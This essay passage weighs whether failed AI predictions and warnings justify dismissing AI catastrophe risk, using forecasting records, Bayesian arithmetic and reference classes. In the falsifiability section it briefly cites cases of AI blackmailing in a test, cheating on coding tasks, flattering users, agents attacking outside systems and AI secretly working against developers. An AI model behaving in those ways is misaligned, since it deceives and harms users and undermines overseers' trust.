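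That comparison is a weak test. It measured accuracy on hydrogen prices and carbon capture as well as on AI, and skill at forecasting those may have little to do with skill at forecasting AI. The AI questions also overlap. Anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four of the results above wrong, so the four together are not much more informative than one.

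### Too slow before and since

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts a result similar to the tournament's. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023 and found that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Results on the MATH benchmark fell at the far upper end of what they had thought possible.

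AI researchers forecast poorly in a survey that Katja Grace ran in the summer of 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write AI 2027, graded it and its 2016 predecessor in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He reported that the 352 researchers who answered in 2016 showed no bias, since six milestones arrived earlier than their median forecast and six later. By the time he graded the 2022 survey, AI had reached nine of that survey's milestones, all earlier than the respondents expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had already been reached when the survey ran. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected this in 2027.

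Alexander suspected that many respondents name a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical forecast moved three years later. The researchers surveyed in 2016 may therefore have been lucky, and their answers on human-level AI were unstable. When Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, it was 2138.

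Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Events have already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts. The table draws on three of the institute's reports, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and on Todd's October 2026 review.

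| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem? | 10% by 2027 (experts, August–September 2025) | AI solved one in September 2026 |
| Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | 14% (experts, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest coding task AI completes with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts, spring 2026) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026, before the survey closed |
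| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These errors count against the forecasters because they ran in the same direction. None is damning alone, since an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and the 33% on the programming test was five problems out of 15.

The panel had sensible reasons to doubt that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem. Many pessimists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. Others noted that the rules require at least two years of scrutiny before anyone wins the money. But the record of human mathematicians turned out to be a poor guide to what AI would do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5%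 chance of solving one that year. Alexander called AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to break down.

There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts from a survey with the results for 2025. The median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The median forecasts were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, as Todd acknowledged.

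Todd ranked the groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest behind, and AI experts were closer but still too slow. The heads of AI companies were a little too fast, since things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. AI 2027 was also too fast, but was among the most accurate. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so this ranking favors his own view, but he also graded his own forecasts. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and by September it had scored about three times that.

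One explanation for the superforecasters' trouble predates most of these results. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggested that people who practise on short-term questions learn that things change more slowly than one expects. That rule works well for elections and treaties but badly for a technology that is improving exponentially. The superforecasters seem to have adjusted. In spring 2026, those on the panel forecast AGI for 2047 if it comes this century, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

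### Ninety percent of the code

Some people who warn about AI have overestimated how fast it would advance. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all code within a year. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the 90% forecast in its list of predictions for the year.

The later end of Amodei's range fell in September 2025. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a website's review of bold claims about AI, concluded that AI was not writing 90% of code by then. The shortfall is hard to measure because nobody counts all the code in the world and Amodei had not specified whose code he meant. His later statement confirms that he was too early. In June 2026 he said only that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies, where one would expect the share to be highest.

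Amodei's dated prediction failed because the change he correctly foresaw came more slowly than he expected. He had a commercial reason to be optimistic, since Anthropic sells AI that writes code. The miss is a good reason to add some months to his other dates, including the 6 to 12 months in his warning about a swarm of AI agents, but it has no bearing on whether such a swarm would be dangerous.

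Other worried forecasters have done better. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* reports that Ajeya Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's forecasts for 2025 were "very, very accurate", and that the two erred mostly by underestimating how much AI companies would earn. The assessment is sympathetic and covers only two people, both of whom forecast often and carefully, so it doesn't show how the average person worried about AI has done.

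### A sceptic's record

Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, is one of the most widely quoted critics of the AI industry. He thinks the technology is overrated and the companies are heading for collapse. Dan Luu, a programmer who had earlier found that most famous futurists were wrong, checked Zitron's record in 2026. As Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, reported, nearly all the predictions that had come due were wrong:

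- In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Its revenue grew 22% the next year and 30% in the first half of 2026.
- He called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job. Gemini had 750 million by the deadline.
- He argued that the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer. It sold for $60 billion.
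- He repeatedly argued in 2024 and 2025 that language models could not get much better, for fundamental reasons.

Luu tried to be fair. He had ChatGPT collect the predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read the posts himself and threw out claims that nobody could test. A Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years, but Zitron had written that it would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out of the score because it was close to certain from the start, and someone who makes enough safe predictions can get an excellent Brier score while being wrong about everything that matters.

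The exercise has weaknesses. Zitron gave no probabilities, so Luu had to infer his confidence from his language, and Luu expected his own post to contain several errors. Zitron also made predictions with dates less often over time. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, a commentary on the post, notes that the documented misses end in November 2025 and that most of his later predictions are untestable or not yet due.

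Zitron is not typical of people who doubt the dangers of AI. He is not an ally of the investors who advise the White House, and he has called Marc Andreessen "a horrible man". Other sceptics have made correct predictions. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks him correct. It marks as false a programmer's prediction that his own company would have AGI by then, on which he had offered to bet up to $100,000.

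### Lists that contain only failures

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects forecasts going back to 1958, includes some badly wrong ones by people known for their warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but the number of American radiologists has grown since.

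The archive doesn't show how often such people are wrong. It labels each forecast "falsified" or "open" and has no label for one that came true. Without the number of correct forecasts, a reader can't calculate an error rate. The State of AI Report, whose graders gave partial credit to the 2024 election forecast, also counts its correct forecasts. In *The Calls We Got Right*, it reports 33 hits, 13 partly right forecasts and 23 misses among the 69 it has graded. Publishing only the 23 misses would make this middling record look much worse than it is.

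The archive also mixes people who feared AI with people who were selling it or looking forward to it. Yudkowsky and Hinton appear beside the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the investors Vinod Khosla and Masayoshi Son, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Son's prediction that computers would beat people on IQ tests within a year is not evidence about the judgment of people who warn of catastrophe. Some entries are hardly predictions. Zuckerberg described "one of our goals", and the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote of "the near future", but the archive gave his statement a deadline of 2021.

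Every falsified forecast that the archive lists from before 2018 came from someone who expected too much of AI, although expecting too little has been the more common mistake in recent years. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that a model from one of OpenAI's series would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That forecast was wrong and would qualify for the archive. AI researchers who did not expect such a feat until around 2054 were much further off, but their forecast would not qualify.

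To find out whether people who warn of AI catastrophe forecast worse than sceptics, researchers have to ask both groups the same questions and count all the answers. The 2022 tournament did this, unlike the archive.

### Why the scores say little about catastrophe

The scored forecasts are fairly firm evidence that, on measurable tasks, AI has mostly improved faster than experts and superforecasters expected, but more slowly than the boldest company heads promised. That undermines the claim that concern about AI rests on a history of exaggerating progress, though rapid progress alone doesn't make AI dangerous.

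Scores can't yet distinguish between forecasters who disagree about extinction. In the tournament, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If each group's risk is spread evenly over the years, those medians imply a chance of extinction by 2030 of about 0.3% for the experts and 0.04% for the superforecasters. If humanity survives to 2030, both Brier scores will round to 0.0000.

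To find more revealing questions, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for events that could happen by 2030 and would most change their minds. One group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%.

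## What a failed warning says about catastrophic risk

Forecasting scores can't yet show who is right about extinction, so anyone who infers a low risk from failed warnings needs another argument. People point out that no catastrophe has happened, that those giving the warnings have been wrong before, or that predictions of doom have always been wrong. Each of these is some evidence of low risk, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how much.

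### No catastrophe so far

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence. The odds on a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Her odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. By December 2026 there has been no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe so far was certain if there won't be one this century, and slightly less than certain if there will, because it might already have happened. If *d* is the chance that a catastrophe coming this century would have happened by now, the likelihood ratio is 1 − *d*.

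If *d* is 2%, Ruth's odds fall to 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.245, a probability of 19.7%. If *d* is 50%, they fall to 0.125, a probability of 11.1%.

| Chance of disaster by now, if one is coming this century | Ruth's belief after seeing none |
|---|---|
| 2% | 19.7% |
| 10% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

How much Ruth should change her mind therefore depends on how soon she expected trouble. The takeoff in the AI 2027 scenario does not begin until 2027, and people who expect AGI in the 2030s gave disaster very little chance of arriving by now, so they are in the top row. Musk's 2014 comment about serious danger within ten years belongs much further down, and anyone who believed it should have revised their view a lot. A critic who says the risk must be small because nothing has happened is assuming that everyone who gave a warning was in the bottom rows.

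Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar point when people took GPT-5 as proof that AGI was far off. He imagined someone who hears in November 2019 that Covid is probably coming, knows nobody who has it by February 2020, and calls it a false alarm. Most people don't notice an epidemic that doubles every few days until shortly before it is widespread, so knowing nobody with Covid that February was almost as likely with a pandemic on the way as without one.

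The comparison doesn't show that AI resembles Covid. In 1976 American health officials feared a swine flu pandemic, and the months that followed were quiet because no pandemic was coming. People at the start of the 1976 and 2020 outbreaks would have seen much the same thing around them, so what they saw was little help in judging whether a pandemic would follow.

However, each year without a catastrophe is some evidence against a hypothesis that predicted one was likely that year. Human Progress, a website that argues against pessimism about the future, likens Yudkowsky to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in the 1970s. It quotes Stewart Brand, once a supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world must fail to end before people admit that the reason for expecting it was wrong. Bayes' rule shows how much confidence should fall over time. If Ruth's hypothesis implied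 a 5% chance of catastrophe every year, her 20% should fall to 13% after ten quiet years and to 5% after thirty. Human Progress predicts that Yudkowsky will never admit a mistake, but other people can update their own estimates whether or not he does.

It is hard to decide which years without a catastrophe should count as evidence. Scott Alexander has compared AI to a drug whose safe dose nobody knows. A cautious friend warns against taking 100 milligrams, then 250, then 500, and each time the patient is fine. The patient concludes that the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The friend had only said that each dose might be the dangerous one. On this view, the safe years with GPT-4 were like the small doses, and are weak evidence about systems that can do a researcher's job. But surviving 500 milligrams does show that the drug is less poisonous than it might have been, and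 the friend should take that into account.

### The record of the person warning

The argument from credibility needs a different calculation. Suppose a stranger named Tom warns of some danger. He is equally likely to be discerning, someone who warns only with good grounds, or indiscriminate, someone who warns about nearly everything. Suppose also that a discerning person's warnings fail 40% of the time and an indiscriminate person's fail 90% of the time.

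Tom gives three warnings, and all three fail. The probability of this is 0.4³ = 0.064 if he is discerning and 0.9³ = 0.729 if he is indiscriminate. The chance that he is discerning is therefore 0.064 ÷ (0.064 + 0.729), or about 8%, down from 31% after his first failure and 16% after his second.

This is why the story of the boy who cried wolf is persuasive, and it supports the failed-predictions argument better than the absence of catastrophe does. Three failures cut trust from 50% to 8%, a much larger change than in any row of Ruth's table except the last. But the calculation holds only under certain conditions.

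Failed warnings are evidence against someone's later warnings only if the same person made them. The mistake by the World Economic Forum's experts is therefore weak evidence about the people who warn of extinction. The warnings must also be predictions that could fail. The pause letter mainly made a request, so it shouldn't count as a failed prediction.

The failures must also be independent to count separately. The fears about GPT-2 and about election deepfakes were both based on the assumption that cheaper forgeries would deceive many more people, so someone who held both fears made one mistake that would look like two. If Tom's three failures all came from a single mistaken assumption, they count as roughly one failure, and trust in him should fall to about 31%.

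A list of only Tom's failed warnings leaves out his successes, which also affect how much to trust him. A discerning person's warning is six times as likely to come true as an undiscerning person's (60% against 10%), so one success would raise trust in Tom from 8% back to just over a third.

Even when all the conditions hold, failed warnings are a weaker reason to dismiss the next one than they seem. Tom's failures lower the chance that his next warning will come true from 35% to 14%, which is still high enough that most people would check the smoke alarm. A warning of human extinction should start from a much lower probability than an ordinary warning, and losing faith in the speaker lowers it further, but not to zero.

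### Yudkowsky's predictions

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who shares the worry about catastrophe, made the best version of the credibility argument in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent, which he called "still extremely high". Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published an essay expressing near certainty that AI would kill everyone. Garfinkel thought that many people had adopted Yudkowsky's estimate on trust, and he examined Yudkowsky's record to see whether it justified that trust.

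In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to lead to human extinction unless superintelligence came first. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) shortens this to the claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but in the passage Garfinkel quotes, 2010 is the deadline for the technology's arrival, not for extinction.

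Two years later, Yudkowsky thought his small team could build the self-improving AI that he expected by about 2010. His institute began designing a programming language for the job. In the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement building an AI that would need little computing power, whereas modern AI has needed enormous amounts.

This comes much closer to meeting the conditions than Trump's remark about "the same people". One identifiable person made all the predictions, two had dates that have passed, and the one about nanotechnology closely resembles what he now says about AI. The failures are not fully independent, because all the predictions were based on a general belief in very rapid technical change.

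Garfinkel told readers that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He later conceded that he had not shown how to weigh these failures against Yudkowsky's long experience of the subject, which left his main claim under-supported. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. When some readers compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, he answered that very few people of that age decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it.

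A critic in the comments objected that anyone who proposes new ideas will have a mixed record. The critic argued that cautious researchers have cleaner records partly because they have made fewer big claims, and that few of them could have come up with the early arguments about AI risk. The critic suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence while still taking his ideas seriously. Garfinkel replied that thinking originally and giving accurate probabilities are separate skills, and that it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

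Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the numbers, but he concluded only that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has studied the problem for a long time. Many of those other people are also very concerned. A reader who followed his advice would lower their estimate of the risk of doom from near certainty to perhaps a few percent, which is still far above what Trump's posts imply.

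### What remains after trust is gone

Discrediting a witness removes that witness's testimony and leaves the jury with the other evidence. It does not prove the opposite of what the witness said, which would require the witness to be wrong more often than chance.

Much of the other evidence on AI does not depend on the reputations of the people giving the warnings. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares set out their case. The review found that the risk of extinction depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky's past predictions do not affect the answers to these questions.

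People who distrust the companies can check some of the evidence themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos, and the results would be just as informative even if Anthropic had issued many false warnings before. A company's reputation matters more for evidence that outsiders can't see, such as the redacted material behind METR's report on Anthropic.

### The record of doomsday predictions

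A critic can also ignore who is speaking and ask how often predictions of doom come true. This means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. Bailey offered such a list in his article against the pause letter:

- In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war.
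- In 1968 Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.
- In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that 75% of animal species would be extinct before 2000.
- In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences that might include human extinction.

Well-informed people made these predictions and attached dates to them, so their failure is evidence against the view that expertise makes predictions of catastrophe reliable. Bailey's conclusion that people should take fears about AI with a grain of salt is reasonable, but how skeptical they should be is harder to judge.

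A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of how likely a prophecy is to come true after earlier ones have failed. If you start with no idea how often a kind of event happens, and it then happens *k* times in *n* trials, the chance of it happening next time is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After four prophecies that all failed, the next has a 1 in 6 chance of coming true. After a hundred failures, the chance is still about 1%. The formula is crude, and people do know something about how rare the end of the world is, so the true figure for a random prophecy is surely lower. But a list of failures cannot by itself justify treating the next warning as impossible. *Memetic Judo #1* similarly calls this a valid but weak argument from past experience.

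Bailey's four cases are also not a fair sample, since he was looking for failures. Scott Alexander criticized this kind of selection in a 2024 essay, responding to a thread that argued fears about AI would turn out like past fears of coffee. He wrote that everyone already knew some past fears were groundless, so one more example adds almost nothing. People also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which killed or poisoned huge numbers of people. To draw a lesson from history, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and the thread made no such comparison.

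Alexander found the same weakness in an argument popular among people who, like him, worry about AI. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is possible, but it is no more evidence about superintelligence than the coffee story is.

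### Choosing what to compare AI with

The result also depends on which class of predictions warnings about AI belong to, and counting can't settle that. Among all predictions of the end of the world, the success rate so far is zero. Warnings from scientists about technology they are building themselves form a much smaller class. It includes warnings from the makers of nuclear weapons, who were right that the weapons could destroy cities.

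Physicists handled a doomsday fear of their own in a more useful way. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people worried that its collisions might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. A technical report answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature all the time. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the ages of planets and the late formation of the Earth to limit how often such natural disasters could happen, and calculated that the risk from colliders was at most about one in a trillion per year.

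That number didn't depend on the failed predictions of Malthus or Ehrlich. The collider was known to be safe because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature without causing a catastrophe. There is no such evidence for AI, since nothing in nature resembles a machine that outthinks people. The collider case doesn't support people who worry about AI either, because the lack of a natural comparison leaves the risk unknown and doesn't make it high.

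Trump's climate comparison, in the post that Raw Story reproduced, is a poorer use of a reference class than Bailey's. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, from a partisan newsletter, had already made a similar comparison.

Trump's figure of twelve years until everyone was dead probably comes from news coverage of a 2018 United Nations report, which set out how far emissions would have to fall by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. Activists and politicians sometimes turned this condition for meeting a target into a deadline for survival, and they deserve criticism for it. But the scientists' main prediction was that the planet would warm, and it has. If climate is the right comparison for AI, it suggests ignoring slogans and listening to the more careful people who study the problem.

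### Harms that people prevented

Some predictions of disaster fail because people act on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to phase the chemicals out. The layer is now slowly recovering. Someone who looked only at the outcome might conclude that the warning had been a false alarm.

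The Y2K bug is a less certain case. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared they would fail when 1999 turned into 2000. Programmers spent years correcting the code, at a cost of billions of dollars, and the new year began with few serious problems. The fault was real and the repairs worked. But countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had little trouble, so some of the more dramatic forecasts would probably have been wrong even without the repairs.

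Ruth can include the effect of precautions in her calculation. Suppose that, if her belief is true, there was a 50% chance that disaster would have begun by now without precautions, and an 80% chance that precautions would have stopped it. The probability of seeing no disaster is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and her belief falls from 20% to 18.4%. Without the precautions, it would have fallen to 11.1%.

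It is hard to argue that precautions have prevented an AI catastrophe that would otherwise have happened by now. Nobody paused AI development in 2023, OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 prevented no known abuse, and the main safety measures since then have been voluntary. The better explanation for the absence of a catastrophe is that the systems weren't capable of causing one.

A warning can also help cause what it predicts. The newsletter that compared AI with the climate argued that companies are hiring fewer people because they expect AI to replace workers, although no one has yet measured a gain in productivity. Alarmists, it argued, then cite the weak hiring as proof. The newsletter offered little evidence that this effect is large. If the effect is large, some forecasts of job losses that seem to have come true should not count in the forecasters' favour.

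### Prophecies that nobody could have recorded

Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Some philosophers therefore think the historical record is misleading. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the risk of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes from past frequencies will systematically underestimate it, because anyone making the estimate must live on a planet where the worst did not happen. Tegmark and Bostrom had earlier argued, for the same reason, that the Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security.

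Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this is a mistake. He compared two imaginary studies of whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. In the first, a researcher studies ten people aged 100 who follow the diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher picked them for having lived so long. In the second, the researcher picks ten people on the diet at random when they are young, and all of them reach 100, which would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas thought humanity's position might resemble the second study more than the first.

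He tested this with a simple model. Before each generation there is some unknown chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. A late generation looks back and counts the eruptions. Two things affect what it should believe:

1. Life has lasted a long time, which is more likely if eruptions are rare.
2. Worlds that survive tend to be the lucky ones, with fewer eruptions than the true rate would usually produce. Given survival, the true rate is therefore probably higher than the count suggests.

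Thomas showed that these effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one. If every eruption is fatal, the survivors will have counted none. He compared this to watching a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. Anyone who saw that would rightly conclude that the chance of heads is close to zero.

If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is evidence that the dangers it has faced were small, and people who warn about AI can't dismiss that record by saying that no one could have observed a different one. But those dangers were asteroids, volcanoes, diseases and, for the past eighty years, nuclear weapons, and surviving them is weak evidence about a machine that nobody has built yet. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that their own reassuring limit did not apply to disasters that become possible only after people develop a certain technology.

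Most of Bailey's examples don't raise this problem, because many people would have survived a famine or an oil shortage and could have reported that Ehrlich or Campbell had been right.

### Can anyone test the claim?

Some critics say that the warnings have never failed because nothing could prove them wrong. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, sets out Andreessen's version as a series of premises. He argued that nobody can test the claim, that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and that the story contradicts itself because its AI is clever enough to destroy the world but can be led astray by a bug or by blind obedience to a rule.

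The charge of contradiction is the weakest of these. People who fear superintelligence usually suppose that it would understand what its makers wanted and pursue something else, as a tax lawyer can understand a law's purpose while looking for a way around it. Bayes' rule already takes into account how extraordinary a claim is. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.1% needs evidence about ten times as probable under the risk hypothesis as under its rival to reach 1%, and over a hundred times as probable to reach 10%.

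The more serious complaint is about testing, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) makes it most fully. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, wrote it in response to critics who said that their business would destroy the world. They criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which claims that AIs trained by present methods will develop preferences very unlike human ones and will kill everyone once they are strong enough. They asked what the theory predicts about the systems that come before a murderous superintelligence, without demanding the superintelligence itself as proof, and argued that if the theory predicts nothing about those systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

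Yudkowsky and Soares offered examples from existing systems, including the blackmail test, a model that cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that became extremely flattering after an update. Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail, cheating and flattery are very human faults, so these cases fit a theory of humanlike AI better than one of alien AI. They added that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because developers train chatbots to seem friendly whatever is going on inside them. Barnett and colleagues compared this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made biscuits is planning to poison the office.

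The biscuit comparison is imperfect. People know a great deal about what colleagues want from a lifetime of dealing with other people, and almost nobody poisons an office. They have no such experience of AI more capable than themselves. An AI's friendly behaviour should still count as some evidence of good aims, but how much depends on how likely an AI with bad aims would be to behave just as well in its present position. If that is nearly certain, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and friendliness is almost no evidence. If such an AI would often give itself away, years of good behaviour are reassuring.

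Barnett and colleagues also argued that AI will pass through many stages between harmless and all-powerful, during which people can find and fix problems. They credited this process with making language models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is also a prediction, so new evidence bears on their view too. They wrote that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems. Ten months later, there were reports that AI agents had attacked outside systems in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. By their own standard, this should have made a larger incident of the same kind more plausible to them.

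People who defend untested warnings sometimes point out that an end point can be easier to predict than the route to it. A physicist can't say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but can be almost sure that it will decay within an hour. That confidence comes from observing many other atoms. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it should be next month. It is fair to ask someone who is 99% sure of doom for a near-term prediction too. A person who puts the risk at 5% because nobody knows how to rule it out has made a smaller claim and needs less support for it.

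Probability theory also requires that if a result would raise someone's estimate of the risk, its absence must lower it. Suppose Ruth puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is an even chance that next year's tests will catch an AI secretly working against its developers. If a positive result would raise her estimate to 25%, a negative one must lower it to 15%, because the two possible estimates have to average to her current 20%. Someone who cites the blackmail test as evidence of danger but ignores every reassuring test breaks this rule, as does someone who cites friendly chatbots as evidence of safety but ignores the hacking.

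Some people who worry about AI risk have said what would reassure them. *Worlds where I wouldn't worry about AI risk* lists some possibilities. The writer thought the most reasonable were that alignment turns out to be easy, that researchers will solve it if they work on it, and that truly dangerous AI is very hard to build. A more exotic one was that the universe is full of aliens with similar values, so humanity's loss would matter less. The writer saw no sign of anything in the near future that would justify ceasing to worry. The list counters the charge that such people can't imagine being wrong, but it gives no dates or measurements, so others would find it hard to tell when a condition had been met.

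### What a false alarm costs

How much these arguments matter to a government depends on what it would do differently. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1%, because 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the precaution would work only half the time, the chance has to be above 2%.

In Ruth's table, all four of her final estimates are above both thresholds. She could conclude that the warners had exaggerated badly, cut her estimate from 20% to 2.4%, and still want the precaution. So showing that a warning was exaggerated often fails to settle a policy dispute. The accuracy of the warners would matter a great deal if the precaution cost 30, as a long halt to all development might, because Ruth would want it at 50% but not at 20%.

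Treating extinction as an enormous loss does not justify every precaution, because some precautions might themselves lead to disaster, for instance by handing the lead to a reckless rival or giving one government control of the technology. If extinction counts as a loss of a trillion, even a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it would justify spending almost 1,000, but the same reasoning applies to the disasters a precaution might cause. When the stakes are that high on both sides, multiplying probability by loss no longer gives a clear answer, and people have to argue about which risk is larger.

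Bailey objected to such precautions, arguing that people can't foresee which ones they will need. He wanted developers to keep learning by trial and error, and he agreed with Hanson that 2023 was too early to design rules for failures no one had seen. Trial and error works well when a failure leaves someone able to correct it, which has been true of nearly everything AI has done so far, but it works badly when an error can't be undone. Anyone who thinks people are terrible at predicting disaster should also have little faith in predictions that there won't be one.

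Responding to false alarms can waste money and cause harm. If only one alarm in 200 is real, a government that answers all of them at a cost of 1 each will spend 200 for every loss of 100 it prevents. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after some recipients developed a rare nerve disorder.

Exaggerated fear can also draw money away from other dangers. A commenter under Garfinkel's essay argued that someone who is 99.99% sure AI will destroy humanity would see almost no value in preventing an engineered plague, since it would matter in only one future out of 10,000. For someone who puts the risk from AI below 50%, the same work loses less than half its value. Garfinkel worried about anxiety among people who expect to die soon, and about the small chance that one of them would do something violent or reckless.

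The greatest harm may come later, when a warning is true and people ignore it. Suppose people normally act on 90% of genuine warnings, but a series of false alarms cuts this to 45%. If a real danger would cause a loss of 100 unless people acted on the warning, the expected loss rises from 10 to 55. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, whose writer thinks an AI takeover is plausible, raised the concern that overconfidence at Yudkowsky's institute had made the whole issue less credible. Garfinkel also thought that extreme estimates lead some people to dismiss the danger, but he wrote that nobody should misrepresent how worried they are, because dishonesty is corrosive.
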